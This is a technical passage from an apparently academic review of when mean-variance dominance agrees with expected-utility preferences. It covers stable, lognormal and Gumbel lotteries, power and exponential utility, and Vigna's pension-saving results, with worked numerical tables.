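The scale c exists for every stable distribution, so it can replace the standard deviation. Lotteries with the same t and β form a location-scale family, and their means are finite if t is above 1. In such a family, a lottery with at least as high a mean and no larger a scale is at least as good for every risk-averse person, and the proof requires a finite mean but not a finite variance. The converse also holds because these lotteries have no lowest possible payoff, so mean-scale dominance coincides with second-order stochastic dominance.

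Paul Samuelson used this idea in *Efficient Portfolio Selection for Pareto-Lévy Investments* (1967). For each mean, he minimized stable dispersion instead of variance, which Markowitz had minimized. *The Problem of Optimal Asset Allocation with Stable Distributed Returns* (Ortobelli, Rachev and Schwartz, 2000) covers several assets whose returns are symmetric stable and jointly elliptical, so every portfolio's return distribution has the same shape and the efficient frontier looks just like Markowitz's.

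They also consider an investor who dislikes a high average of |return − mean|^r, with r below t so that the average is finite. They compare the best mix of cash and shares under normal and stable fits to daily returns on the American S&P 500, German DAX 30 and French CAC 40 indexes. The best mix holds more cash under the stable fit in every case except the DAX 30 with r = 1.35. Someone who assumes normal returns therefore tends to hold too many shares.

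Requiring the same t and β for every asset is restrictive, since estimates rarely match across assets. *Asymptotic stochastic dominance rules for sums of i.i.d. random variables* (Ortobelli, Lando and colleagues, 2016) covers cases where t or β differs, for t above 1.

When two lotteries differ only in β, neither second-order dominates the other. The one with the higher β has a thinner tail of losses but a fatter tail of gains, and at equal means a dominant lottery cannot have the fatter tail on either side. The less skewed lottery does have a smaller average of |X − mean|^p for every p from 1 up to t, but this is a weaker ordering of risk, and some risk-averse people will not follow it.

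Their theorem states that, of two lotteries with the same β, the one with the higher t is better for every risk-averse person if its scale is no larger and its mean is no lower. This is true for symmetric lotteries but not for every β. Two lotteries with β = 1, scale 0.10 and the same mean, one with t = 1.8 and the other with t = 1.5, provide a counterexample. At a = 5, their penalties are 0.060 and 0.100, so the person prefers the lottery with t = 1.8, as the theorem predicts. At a = 40, the penalties are 0.319 and 0.283, so the person prefers the lottery with t = 1.5.

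The proof assumes that the two cumulative distribution functions cross only once. When β = 1, a lower t makes the tail of losses thinner, and the functions cross more than once. Average shortfalls change smoothly with β, so the theorem must also fail when β is close enough to 1. The reversal here occurs only when a is above about 27, which is extreme risk aversion for lotteries of this scale, so the theorem remains a reasonable guide for most people.

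Ortobelli, Lando and colleagues tested a combined rule on 2,242 US shares, using a year of returns to February 2015. The rule identified 329 shares as worse than some other share on t, β, scale and mean together. Second-order dominance held in the actual returns for 231 of them (70%). In a related test on S&P 500 shares from 2000 to 2014, Ortobelli and Petronio (2015), in *Choices based on asymptotic approximation*, rebuilt a portfolio every month subject to a minimum t and a maximum |β|. Stricter limits mostly reduced realized risk but had no clear effect on final wealth.

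### Axioms for the mean-variance score

*Stochastic Dominance Under Independent Noise* (Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz, 2019) derives the mean-variance score from three conditions on certainty equivalents. The first is that a sure amount is worth itself, and the second is that more spread at the same mean never raises a lottery's value. Blier-Wong and colleagues also use these two. The third, additivity, is that the value of the sum of two independent lotteries equals the sum of their values.

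The only certainty equivalents that satisfy all three are the mean minus a non-negative constant times the variance. The theorem applies to valuations that give a finite number to every lottery whose moments are all finite. These lotteries include some with fairly fat tails, such as lognormal losses, but no stable lottery with t below 2.

The proof uses the fact that if X and Y have the same mean and X has the lower variance, there is an independent background risk Z such that X + Z second-order dominates Y + Z. By the condition on spread, X + Z is worth at least as much as Y + Z. By additivity, the value of Z cancels, so X is worth at least as much as Y.

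Lotteries with equal means and equal variances must then have equal values. Suppose X were worth more than Y. Summing many independent copies of each would multiply the gap in value. Adding one small risk to the X side would give that side the larger variance, so it could not be worth more than the Y side. But with enough copies, the gap exceeds the value lost to the small risk, so the X side would still be worth more, which is a contradiction. Value can therefore depend only on mean and variance, and additivity makes it linear in the variance.

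Exponential utility seems to contradict this theorem because its certainty equivalent satisfies all three conditions for bounded lotteries, yet it is not a mean-variance score. In the previous section, a person with a = 5 valued a left-skewed Gumbel lottery at −0.194 and a normal lottery with the same mean and a higher variance at −0.156. By the theorem, there is some background risk Z for which every risk-averse person, including this one, prefers the Gumbel lottery plus Z to the normal lottery plus Z. Z cannot have a finite certainty equivalent, because it would then cancel from both sides and this person would value the Gumbel lottery above the normal one, which is false.

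Z must have an expected exponential utility of minus infinity. Both sums then have expected utility minus infinity, so the effect of Z cannot be cancelled. Pomatto and colleagues build Z from a normal risk and a small chance of additional fat-tailed noise, and show that fat tails are necessary. Exponential utility is not a counterexample, because it does not give a finite value to every lottery in the domain.

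Exponential utility reappears on smaller domains. *Monotone Additive Statistics* (Mu, Pomatto and colleagues, 2021) considers bounded lotteries and replaces the condition on spread with the requirement that a lottery that always pays at least as much as another is worth at least as much. The only valuations that remain are weighted averages of exponential certainty equivalents, including those of risk-loving people and, as limits, the mean and the best and worst outcomes.

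For lotteries that have all moments, the same requirement leaves only the mean. *Monotone additive statistics on heavy-tailed convolution semigroups* (Fritz, Mu and Tamuz, 2019) shows that a Laplace lottery can serve as the background risk if the original lotteries have tails that shrink at least exponentially. When the Laplace lottery is wide enough, everyone who likes money prefers the sum with the higher mean. This does not constrain a person with exponential utility, because such a wide Laplace lottery is worth minus infinity to them.

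Pomatto and colleagues' domain excludes stable lotteries with t between 1 and 2. Whitmeyer (2026), in *Two Moments for Risk-Monotone Additive Statistics*, keeps their three conditions but varies the domain. When the domain contains every lottery with a finite average of |X|^p, the conditions still yield the mean-variance score if p is at least 2, but only the mean if p is between 1 and 2.

If the domain includes lotteries with infinite variance, anyone who accepts the three conditions must be risk neutral. Such a lottery can be approximated by bounded lotteries that are less spread out and whose variances grow without limit, so any positive penalty on variance would make the original lottery worth less than every finite amount.

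If independent stable lotteries share t and β, the c^t of their sum is the sum of their c^t, just as variances add for normal lotteries. The mean minus a constant times c^t therefore satisfies all three conditions on the family of stable lotteries with that t and β. Whitmeyer's theorem implies that no finite valuation can extend this rule to every lottery with a finite mean and still meet them. Fritz and colleagues show that if the domain also includes every lottery with a finite average of |X|^p for some p below 1, many of which have no mean, no valuation can add up across independent lotteries, respect the preference for more money and value a sure amount at itself.

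## How does power utility change the answer?

Power utility is defined only for positive wealth. If an investor starts with wealth 1, final wealth is 1 plus the return. Normal, Laplace, Gumbel and most skew-normal returns can fall below −1, which makes wealth negative and leaves expected utility undefined. The location-scale theorem is little help here because it applies only when expected utility exists. Boyle and Conniffe, in *Compatibility of Expected Utility and µ/σ Approaches to Risk*, note that some location-scale families, such as certain uniform distributions, keep wealth positive, but they find these implausible as models of wealth.

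### Wealth close to zero

The usual repair is to truncate the distribution, which means discarding outcomes below some cut-off. If the cut-off is zero, expected utility is defined but may still be minus infinity. Let f₀ be the probability density at zero wealth. Outcomes between 0 and a small amount c contribute about

f₀ × ∫ w^(1−g) dw, taken from 0 to c

to the average of w^(1−g). This integral is finite when g is below 2 and infinite otherwise. From g = 2 upwards, any positive f₀ therefore gives an expected utility of minus infinity. For example, if wealth follows a right-skewed Gumbel distribution with mean 1.10 and standard deviation 0.30, the chance of losing everything is about 1 in 10²⁷, yet a person with g = 2 refuses the lottery.

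A positive cut-off makes expected utility finite, but the ranking can then depend on the cut-off. For example, suppose two lotteries over wealth are normal, A with mean 1.10 and standard deviation 0.30, and B with mean 1.00 and standard deviation 0.20. The table shows their certainty equivalents for a person with g = 5.

| Cut-off | Chance that A falls below it | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01% | 0.20 | 0.65 |
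| 0.10 | 0.04% | 0.68 | 0.86 |
| 0.30 | 0.4% | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| 0.50 | 2.3% | 0.92 | 0.90 |

The person prefers B when the cut-off is below about 0.41 and A when it is higher. If a simulation discards only negative wealth, its smallest positive draw acts as the cut-off. With a million draws from A, that draw is typically about 0.0004, and it alone lowers the calculated certainty equivalent to about 0.01.

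Another fix is to add a constant to wealth, but this changes the person's risk aversion as well as the lottery. Someone with g = 5 and wealth near 1 has an absolute risk aversion of about 5. Adding 1 to every outcome reduces it to about 2.5, so the study then ranks lotteries for a much less cautious person.

In *Relative risk aversion must be close to 1*, Moshe Levy (2024) shows how much power utility depends on outcomes near zero. Suppose a person must choose between a total wealth of $1 and a fair coin toss that leaves them with either one cent or a prize. If g is above 1.15, they take the dollar even when the prize is all the wealth in the world. A similar test with a 1% chance of that prize rules out values of g below 0.75. Levy concludes that g must be close to 1. It seems safer to conclude only that power utility with a larger g describes people badly when they might be left with a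 few cents. It may still describe them well when they risk a fifth of their wealth.

### Lognormal wealth

Lognormal wealth avoids the problem. Wealth W is lognormal if ln W is normal, so W is always positive, and outcomes near zero are rare enough that expected power utility is finite for every g. Let m and v be the mean and variance of ln W. The average of W^(1−g) is then exp((1−g)m + (1−g)²v/2), which gives

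CE = exp(m + (1−g)v/2)

The mean M and standard deviation s of wealth itself satisfy M = exp(m + v/2) and 1 + s²/M² = exp(v). Substituting these gives

CE = M(1 + s²/M²)^(−g/2)

The formula also holds for log utility, with g = 1. The certainty equivalent rises with M and falls with s, so a person with power utility always follows mean-variance dominance among lognormal lotteries.

In fact, every risk-averse person prefers the lottery with mean-variance dominance. Suppose lottery 1 has at least as high a mean as lottery 2 and no larger a ratio s/M. Multiplying lottery 1 by M₂/M₁, which is at most 1, and then by an independent lognormal variable with mean 1 gives the distribution of lottery 2. The first step never raises the payoff and the second only adds noise, so lottery 1 second-order dominates lottery 2. The argument covers mean-variance dominance because the dominant lottery has both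 the higher mean and the lower s/M.

Second-order dominance also ranks some pairs that mean-variance dominance doesn't. Every risk-averse person prefers a lottery with mean 2.0 and standard deviation 0.3 to one with mean 1.0 and standard deviation 0.2, because the first lottery's ratio of standard deviation to mean (s/M) is 0.15 and the second's is 0.20. *Conditions of Equivalence Among E-V, SSD, and E-H Portfolio Selection Criteria* states the same result for efficient portfolios. If returns are lognormal, every portfolio that passes the second-order test is also mean-variance efficient, but some mean-variance efficient portfolios fail that test.

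The mean-variance score does less well. Let A and B have the same means and standard deviations as before, but now with lognormal wealth:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.10 | 1.00 |
| Standard deviation | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Score with k = 5 | 0.875 | 0.900 |
| Certainty equivalent with g = 5 | 0.919 | 0.907 |

The score ranks B above A, but the person prefers A. The score would rank A first if k were below 4, but it would then misrank other choices. With k = 3.9, for instance, a lottery with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.05 scores higher than a sure 0.9945, although the person values that lottery at only 0.9938.

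The score also depends on the unit of wealth. If all amounts are halved, the scores with k = 5 become 0.494 for A and 0.475 for B, so A now has the higher score. The person's ranking doesn't change, because only proportions matter under power utility. For small risks the formula is close to M − (g/2)s²/M, so the matching k is about g/M and falls as wealth grows.

Boyle and Conniffe extend the dominance result beyond lognormal wealth to any family of wealth distributions that an increasing concave function, such as the logarithm, turns into a location-scale family. Dominance then holds for every utility function that stays concave when written in terms of the transformed variable. With the logarithm, power utility qualifies if g is at least 1. Their result also covers the Pareto distribution, a common model of high incomes. Someone with g = 5 would value Pareto lotteries with the means and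 standard deviations of A and B at 1.013 and 0.948. Both values are higher than under lognormal wealth because a Pareto lottery has a guaranteed minimum, here 0.87 for A and 0.84 for B.

### Fat tails in log wealth

When g is above 1, power utility over wealth is the same as exponential utility over log wealth with a = g − 1, so the earlier results for exponential utility carry over. If log wealth is normal, the score *of log wealth* with k = g − 1 ranks every pair exactly as the person does. If log wealth is Laplace with a standard deviation of 0.20, the person refuses the lottery once g reaches about 8.1. If log wealth is stable with infinite variance, the person refuses it at any g above 1, unless the distribution is fully skewed to the right.

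John Geweke drew attention to this problem in *A note on some limitations of CRRA utility* (2001), which calls the existence of expected utility "fragile". Ñíguez, Paya and colleagues (2012) explain in *On the stability of the constant relative risk aversion (CRRA) utility* that if log consumption follows a Student's t distribution instead of a normal one, expected power utility does not exist for any g other than 1. Economic data are often insufficient to distinguish the two distributions, so the choice between them can be a matter of convenience. Learning can cause the same failure, because someone who believes that log consumption is normal but has to estimate its variance from data will usually forecast with a Student's t distribution.

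Ñíguez and colleagues propose a replacement, a normal density multiplied by a polynomial, which can be skewed and more peaked than the normal but always gives a finite expected utility. They fit it to 598 months of US consumption growth. The data had an excess kurtosis (0 for a normal distribution) of 9.1, though three extreme months inflated that figure, and the fitted distributions had about 3. Expected utility stays finite because the far tails still shrink about as fast as normal ones. The proposal rules out the extreme outcomes that can make expected utility infinite, so it helps only people who are confident that such outcomes cannot happen.

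### Feldstein's objection

Feldstein (1969), in *Mean-Variance Analysis in the Theory of Liquidity Preference and Portfolio Selection*, showed that indifference curves do not always bend upwards, as Tobin had argued, when utility is logarithmic and wealth is lognormal. Holding the lognormal certainty equivalent constant gives the slope for any g:

slope = g·s·M / (M² + (g + 1)s²)

Along a curve, the slope rises until s reaches M/√(g + 1), which is 0.71M for log utility and 0.41M for g = 5, and then falls towards zero. The slope never exceeds g/(2√(g + 1)), which is 0.35 for log utility and 1.02 for g = 5.

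The bend matters because textbooks find the best portfolio where an indifference curve touches the line of available portfolios. Suppose final wealth is lognormal and a person with log utility can choose any point on the line M = 1 + 0.3s. A curve touches the line at s = 0.44, where the certainty equivalent is 1.055. Beyond that point the certainty equivalent falls, then rises again and passes 1.055 at about s = 3.9, so the point of contact is the best choice only among nearby points.

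Several economists, including Mayshar (1978) in *A note on feldstein's criticism of mean-variance analysis*, replied that Feldstein's objection does not apply to his own example. His investor divides wealth between cash and one risky asset, as in Tobin's model, so the location-scale theorem applies. A portfolio split evenly between cash and a lognormal asset is not itself lognormal, because it can never lose more than half its value. The curves for the portfolios this investor can hold therefore bend upwards. Meyer's theorem gives the same result in general.

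The reply doesn't cover a choice among many portfolios, each treated as lognormal. Edwin Elton and Martin Gruber studied that case in 1974 and saw no problem with the shape of the curves. Boyle and Conniffe show, however, that the point of contact is the true optimum only if the set of available portfolios curves more sharply than the indifference curve, or ends before the two can cross again. In the example above, a limit of s = 1 on available portfolios would be enough.

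### The two-term approximation

Power utility also has an approximate link to mean and variance that doesn't depend on lognormal wealth. A Taylor series writes the utility of wealth W in terms of its distance from the mean M:

U(W) = U(M) + U′(M)(W − M) + ½U″(M)(W − M)² + …

The distance W − M averages zero and its square averages s², so stopping after the squared term gives

expected utility ≈ U(M) + U″(M)s²/2

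For power utility, U″(M) is −g·M^(−g−1). With g = 5, the approximate expected utilities are equivalent to sure amounts of 0.957 for A and 0.919 for B. Both are higher than the exact lognormal values, 0.919 for A and 0.907 for B, but the ranking is correct.

Adding more terms can make the estimate worse. For A, adding the skewness term raises the estimate to 1.011, and adding the fourth-power term lowers it to 0.900. Jondeau and Rockinger (2006), in *Optimal Portfolio Allocation under Higher Moments*, cite other examples in which an extra term worsens the fit, and note that there is no general rule for where to stop.

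Otto Loistl showed in 1976 that the full series converges only over a limited range of wealth. For power utility it is a series in powers of (W − M)/M, so it converges only when wealth is between 0 and 2M. Jondeau and Rockinger consider this range wide enough for shares and bonds if investors cannot sell short, but possibly too narrow for options, which can multiply in value. Lognormal wealth has no upper limit, and A has a 0.3% chance of exceeding 2M. A's full series therefore diverges, even though its expected utility is finite and the first two terms are useful.

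A shorter holding period helps because the higher terms shrink faster than the variance. Suppose A and B are the results of twelve independent and identical months. The monthly versions of the two lotteries are:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.0080 | 1.0000 |
| Standard deviation | 0.078 | 0.057 |
| Score with k = 5 | 0.9927 | 0.9918 |
| Certainty equivalent with g = 5 | 0.9930 | 0.9919 |

The yearly score ranked B first, but the monthly score ranks A first, as the person does.

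*A General Mean-Variance Approximation to Expected Utility for Short Holding Periods* (1981) notes that an investor with power or log utility treats each period as if it were the last, so choosing well each month also means choosing well over the year, at least when returns are independent. It also cites Nils Hakansson's warning that repeatedly choosing portfolios that are efficient in a single period can be disastrous. Some of these portfolios have high means but are so risky that an investor who keeps choosing them may lose almost everything.

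### Efficient portfolios over one period

Whelan (2026), in *Expected Utility Maximization and the Optimal Portfolio of Risky Assets*, applies the two-term approximation to any concave utility function and finds that the investor's risky holdings are exactly proportional to the tangency portfolio, the risky portfolio with the highest Sharpe ratio.

Bodnar, Ivasiuk and colleagues (2020), in *Mean-variance efficiency of optimal power and logarithmic utility portfolios*, study investors who hold only risky assets and treat the return on every portfolio as approximately lognormal. The mean-variance frontier is then the curve

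(M − R)² = H(s² − V₀)

where R and V₀ are the mean and variance of the portfolio with the smallest variance of all. These means include the original investment, so a 5% return is 1.05. H sets how steeply the mean rises with risk.

Bodnar and colleagues prove that the power-utility investor's best portfolio is on this curve, and that it is mean-variance efficient if and only if R is positive and g is at least a minimum value. When V₀ is small, the minimum is close to

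2H + 2√(H(1 + H))

If H is 0.25, the minimum is about 1.6, so a person with log utility has no best portfolio. If H is 0.04, the minimum is about 0.5.

The minimum g comes from the same feature of the indifference curves that troubled Feldstein. For large risks, the curve of available portfolios has a slope of about √H, while the indifference curves are never steeper than g/(2√(g + 1)). Setting the two slopes equal gives the formula for the minimum g, below which every increase in risk looks worthwhile.

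Suppose H = 0.25, R = 1.05 and the smallest standard deviation is 0.15. An investor with g = 5 chooses a mean of 1.117 and a standard deviation of 0.201. Maximising the score with k = 5 gives a more cautious portfolio, with a mean of 1.100 and a standard deviation of 0.180. Both portfolios are efficient, and the difference between them is worth only 0.2% of wealth to the investor. As g grows, the best portfolio approaches the one with the lowest s/M but never becomes the portfolio with the smallest variance.

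The portfolio in the theorem is the best one only among those with moderate risk, because under the lognormal formula the certainty equivalent eventually rises without limit as borrowing and short selling increase, whatever g is. Bodnar and colleagues assume that the standard deviation is small relative to the mean, which rules out heavily leveraged portfolios. In reality, such portfolios can also lose more than the investor's entire wealth, so nobody with power utility would hold them.

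### Efficient portfolios over many years

Vigna (2013), in *On efficiency of mean-variance based portfolio selection in defined contribution pension schemes*, reaches the opposite conclusion for people who can trade continuously until they retire. She proves that the best strategies for log, power and exponential utility are not mean-variance efficient unless the horizon is zero, the Sharpe ratio is zero, or the person is infinitely risk averse. The inefficiency grows with the horizon and the Sharpe ratio, and shrinks with risk aversion.

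In her example, a saver starts with 1 and adds 0.1 a year. Cash returns 3% and shares return 8% on average with a volatility of 15%, which gives a Sharpe ratio of one third. The table compares a saver with g = 5 to an efficient saver whose final wealth has the same standard deviation.

| Years | Mean, power utility | Mean, efficient | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.157 | 1.158 | 0.1% |
| 5 | 1.90 | 1.94 | 2.3% |
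| 10 | 3.14 | 3.47 | 9.5% |
| 20 | 7.11 | 10.78 | 34% |
| 40 | 26.9 | 119.8 | 78% |

Over 20 years, the shortfall is 88% with log utility and 64% with g = 2. With g = 5, it is 5% if the Sharpe ratio is 0.2 and 84% if it is 0.5.

The formulas behind the table show why the gap widens. Let C be the amount that the saver would have by holding only cash, T the number of years and q the Sharpe ratio. With power utility, final wealth has a mean of

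C·exp(q²T/g)

and a standard deviation of √(exp(q²T/g²) − 1) times that mean. The efficient saver's mean is

C + √(exp(q²T) − 1) × standard deviation

For small q²T, the two means are nearly equal. Over long horizons, the square root in the efficient saver's formula grows exponentially.

This is consistent with Bodnar and colleagues, because their investor chooses fixed holdings for one period, while Vigna's efficient saver can also adjust holdings after gains and losses, so final wealth can have a very different distribution. Vigna shows that the efficient strategy minimises the average squared distance between final wealth and a target. The strategy puts more money into shares after losses and less after gains, so final wealth never exceeds the target and has a long tail on the loss side.

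In the 20-year example the target is 11.54, and final wealth equals the target minus a lognormal amount. That amount has about a 0.5% probability of exceeding 11.54, which would leave the saver in debt. Savers with power utility would not accept this risk at any mean, so they prefer the mean-variance inefficient portfolio. People with exponential utility can also prefer a dominated strategy. Their shortfall over 20 years is 28%, even though their own final wealth is normally distributed, because final wealth under the efficient alternative is not.

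Vigna also simulated the 20 years 1,000 times without letting savers borrow or sell short. In these simulations, the two strategies aim for roughly the same mean, and the target is 7.43.

| Final wealth | Efficient strategy | Power utility, g = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile | 3.65 | 4.05 |
| Median | 7.10 | 6.45 |
| 95th percentile | 7.40 | 10.63 |
| Mean | 6.54 | 6.78 |
| Standard deviation | 1.22 | 2.05 |

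She recommends the efficient strategy for pensions, arguing that most savers would not give up a likely result near the target for about a one-in-three chance of exceeding it. That view of savers is reasonable, but it implies that power utility does not describe them. A person with power utility still values money above the target and cares most about the worst outcomes, which are better under the less efficient strategy.

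## What sets the rate of agreement?

For a person with exponential utility, the rate depends on how far apart the lotteries' means and variances are compared with how much their shapes differ. Subtracting one lottery's cumulant expansion from another's gives

CE₁ − CE₂ = mean gap − (a/2) × variance gap + (a²/6) × κ₃ gap − (a³/24) × κ₄ gap + …

where each gap is lottery 1's value minus lottery 2's. The first two terms are the gap in score with k = a. The later terms cover everything the score leaves out.

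The weights come from the derivatives of the utility function. Each derivative of exponential utility after the first is −a times the previous one, so, as *Risk Aversion in the Small and in the Large* notes, the second, third and fourth derivatives are −a, a² and −a³ times the first. The divisors 2, 6 and 24 are the factorials in a Taylor series.

### What each gap does

If lottery 1 has mean-variance dominance, the first two terms add up to a positive margin, and the person prefers lottery 1 unless the later terms are negative and outweigh that margin. A wider gap in mean or variance in lottery 1's favour increases the margin. A skewness gap in lottery 2's favour offsets it, and so do fatter tails in lottery 1.

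Scale affects the rate of agreement because the variance, κ₃ and κ₄ terms grow at different rates. Skewness is κ₃ divided by the cube of the standard deviation (*Beyond implied volatility*), so at a fixed skewness κ₃ grows with that cube. Doubling both standard deviations multiplies the variance term by 4, the κ₃ term by 8 and the κ₄ term by 16. Raising a from 1 to 5 multiplies the same terms by 5, 25 and 125.

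As risk aversion a approaches zero, the person ranks lotteries by their means, which never contradicts dominance. As a grows without limit, the certainty equivalent of a bounded lottery approaches its worst payoff, so a very risk-averse person agrees with dominance mostly when the dominant lottery also has the better worst payoff.

### A worked rate

Two Gumbel lotteries each have a standard deviation of 0.20, but one is skewed to the left and the other to the right. The left-skewed lottery has the higher mean, by an amount drawn uniformly from 0 to 0.20. Because the variances are equal, it dominates the other in mean-variance terms and has the higher score at every k.

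The person agrees only if the mean gap makes up for the worse shape. From the two Gumbel formulas, the gap must exceed

D = (1/a) ln[Γ(1 − ab)/Γ(1 + ab)] − 1.154b

where b is 0.156. D is 0.003 at a = 1, 0.031 at a = 3 and 0.120 at a = 5. The chance that a uniform draw from 0 to 0.20 exceeds D is 1 − D/0.20, so the rates of agreement are about 98%, 84% and 40%. The rate reaches zero at about a = 5.7.

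Both lotteries have the same κ₄, so κ₃ is the first term that separates their shapes. It accounts for 0.027 of the 0.031 at a = 3, but only 0.076 of the 0.120 at a = 5. The rest comes from the fifth and later odd cumulants. Using only the terms up to κ₃ would predict an agreement rate of 62% at a = 5, when the true rate is 40%.

This calculation does not show that 0.20 is the right range for the mean gaps. The next table keeps the person and the two shapes but changes how the pairs are drawn.

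| Procedure | a = 1 | a = 3 | a = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean gap uniform from 0 to 0.20 | 98% | 84% | 40% |
| Mean gap uniform from 0 to 0.10 | 97% | 69% | 0% |
| Two independent means from 0 to 0.20, keeping pairs where the left-skewed lottery's is higher | 97% | 71% | 16% |
| Mean gap from 0 to 0.20, with a coin toss to decide which lottery has the higher mean | 99% | 92% | 70% |
| Mean gap from 0 to 0.20, right-skewed standard deviation 0.25 | 100% | 97% | 58% |
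| Mean gap from 0 to 0.20, both standard deviations 0.10 | over 99% | 98% | 95% |

At a = 5, the rate ranges from 0% to 95%. Halving the range of mean gaps lowers it from 40% to 0%, because no gap then reaches 0.120. Drawing the two means independently from the same range, 0 to 0.20, lowers it to 16%, because two independent draws are more often close together than far apart. The coin toss raises it to 70%, because the person always agrees when the right-skewed lottery has the higher mean.

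A rate of agreement, such as 40% for a = 5, therefore means little without the procedure that drew the pairs, because it doesn't depend on exponential utility or Gumbel returns alone. A study that reports a rate should give at least the distribution of mean gaps, the standard deviations and the value of a.

### Short holding periods

When the length of the holding period changes, the mean gap and the spread both change with it. *Risk Aversion in the Small and in the Large* gives an exact formula for one payoff that is useful here:

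αW + β(W² − h)

W is a normal variable with mean zero and variance h, where h is the length of the period in years. With a negative β, the investor collects a small gain when W barely moves and takes a loss when W moves a long way, roughly like someone who has sold options. The payoff is then skewed to the left. The penalty (the mean minus the certainty equivalent) is

βh − ln(1 + 2aβh)/(2a) + aα²h/(2(1 + 2aβh))

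For short periods, this is close to (a/2)α²h + (aβ² − a²α²β)h². The main variance penalty shrinks in proportion to h, and the effect of skewness in proportion to h².

Suppose a = 5, α = 0.20, and β is −0.05 for one investment and 0.05 for the other. Their variances are equal. Over a year, the penalties are 0.219 and 0.076, so the left-skewed investment needs a mean 0.143 higher to match the other. Over a month, the penalties are 0.0088 and 0.0081, so it needs a mean only 0.0007 higher.

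The person agrees with dominance in 28% of pairs when the left-skewed investment's yearly advantage in mean return is uniformly distributed from 0 to 0.20, and in 96% when the period is a month and the advantage is a twelfth as large. This improvement depends on the bend in the payoff resetting each month, since splitting a year of independent, identically distributed daily returns into months doesn't alone change the rate of agreement.

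### A 95% chance of the top prize

Dominance can fail even when one lottery looks much better than the other. *A lattice approach to the Beta distribution induced by stochastic dominance* compares two lotteries. One pays 1 with probability 0.95 and nothing otherwise, and the other pays an amount drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.

| | 95% chance of 1 | Uniform |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.95 | 0.50 |
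| Variance | 0.0475 | 0.0833 |
| Skewness | −4.1 | 0 |
| Certainty equivalent, a = 5 | 0.575 | 0.323 |
| Certainty equivalent, a = 20 | 0.150 | 0.150 |
| Certainty equivalent, a = 40 | 0.075 | 0.092 |

The first lottery has nearly twice the mean and a little over half the variance, yet anyone with exponential utility and a above 20 prefers the uniform one. Someone this risk averse cares almost entirely about payoffs within about 1/a of zero. The uniform lottery pays an amount in that range with a probability of about 1/a, and the first lottery pays zero with a probability of 0.05, so the two probabilities are equal at a = 20.

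This is extreme risk aversion, with a times the standard deviation above 4 for both lotteries. We can infer little from the example about people with a = 5, who value the first lottery much more highly. The cumulant expansion is also useless at a = 20, where its first four terms add up to about −16 although the true gap is zero. At a = 1, the same terms give 0.4590, and the true gap is 0.4589.

A wider gap in means usually makes the two rankings more likely to agree, but within the Beta family it can make them less likely to, as with the earlier pair whose means were 0.35 and 0.92. If we start from the uniform lottery and hold its variance at 0.083, the highest mean the family can approach is about 0.908. At that limit, the lottery pays 1 with probability 0.908 and nothing otherwise. A person with risk aversion a above about 11 prefers the uniform lottery, even though its mean is 0.408 lower.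 If the uniform lottery were instead shifted up by 0.408, everyone who likes money would prefer the shifted one.

### Why more skewness isn't always better

Adding a rule that higher skewness is better does not reliably correct the mean-variance ranking. The sign of the κ₃ term and the positive third derivative of exponential and power utility both seem to support the rule, but the terms after κ₃ can outweigh the κ₃ term.

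Suppose a person with a = 1 compares these two lotteries:

| | Coin toss | Three outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Payoffs | 1 or −1, equal chances | −3 (4%), 0 (93%), 4 (3%) |
| Mean | 0 | 0 |
| Variance | 1 | 0.84 |
| Skewness | 0 | 1.09 |
| Certainty equivalent | −0.434 | −0.550 |

The three-outcome lottery has the same mean as the coin toss, a lower variance and a higher skewness, but the person prefers the coin toss. They would still prefer the coin toss if every payoff of the three-outcome lottery rose by 0.1, which would give that lottery a higher mean too. The lower variance is worth 0.08 to the person and the higher skewness 0.14, but the κ₄ term subtracts 0.45. The gain of 4 produces the positive skewness, and the 4% chance of losing 3 accounts for most of the reduction in the lottery's value to the person. When a is below about 0.68, the person prefers the three-outcome lottery.

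Brockett and Kahane proved in *Risk, Return, Skewness and Preference* (1992) that such reversals exist for every utility function whose derivatives alternate strictly in sign, which includes exponential and power utility. Someone with such a utility function may choose the lottery with the lower mean, higher variance and lower positive skewness. In *A Reexamination of the Relationship Between Preferences and Moment Orderings* (1998), Brockett and Garven constructed examples with equal means in which both lotteries have smooth, single-peaked distributions, so the reversals don't depend on lotteries with only two or three possible payoffs.

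Brockett and Kahane also show that a person can prefer the higher variance when both distributions are as close as one likes to normal in shape. A very small part of one distribution can cause this. Take a lottery that is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.20 in 99.9% of cases, and normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in the other 0.1%. Its overall standard deviation is 0.202, and on a graph it would be hard to tell from a normal lottery. At a = 5, the person values it at −1.12, but values an exactly normal lottery with mean 0 and a higher standard deviation of 0.21 at −0.110.

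With exponential utility and normal lotteries, the score with k = a reproduces every choice. This contradicts the stronger claim in Brockett and Garven's 1994 working paper, an earlier version of the argument, that even exact normality justifies mean-variance analysis only for quadratic utility.

Brockett and Garven also object to the phrase "other things being equal". Economists often ask how a person responds to more skewness when all the other moments stay the same. This change is impossible for lotteries on a bounded range, because two such lotteries that match in every other moment also match in the third. Raising the skewness therefore always changes another moment, and the person may care more about that change. The bounded range matters because the lognormal distribution, which is unbounded, shares all its moments with other distributions.

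### When skewness can settle the ranking

Economists call two lotteries skewness comparable if, once both are rescaled to mean 0 and variance 1, everyone whose utility has a positive third derivative ranks them the same way. This holds whenever the two rescaled cumulative distribution functions cross exactly twice, which is easy to check. Within a set of comparable lotteries, each person's preferences depend only on the mean, variance and skewness. If two of these lotteries have the same mean and variance, anyone whose utility has a positive third derivative prefers the more right-skewed one.

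The two Gumbel shapes pass the test, which is why the right-skewed one was worth more at every a. The coin toss and the three-outcome lottery fail it because their rescaled distribution functions cross three times.

All two-outcome lotteries are comparable with one another, and their skewness depends only on the probability of the better outcome. Even among comparable lotteries, though, mean-variance dominance can disagree with expected utility. Suppose someone has wealth of 1 and a 10% chance of losing all of it. They can cut that chance to 5% by paying the fair price of 0.05. The mean stays at 0.90 and the variance falls from 0.090 to 0.0475, so paying is better by mean-variance dominance. But the skewness falls from −2.7 to −4.1, and a person with exponential utility and a above about 14 refuses, because paying lowers the worst outcome from 0 to −0.05.

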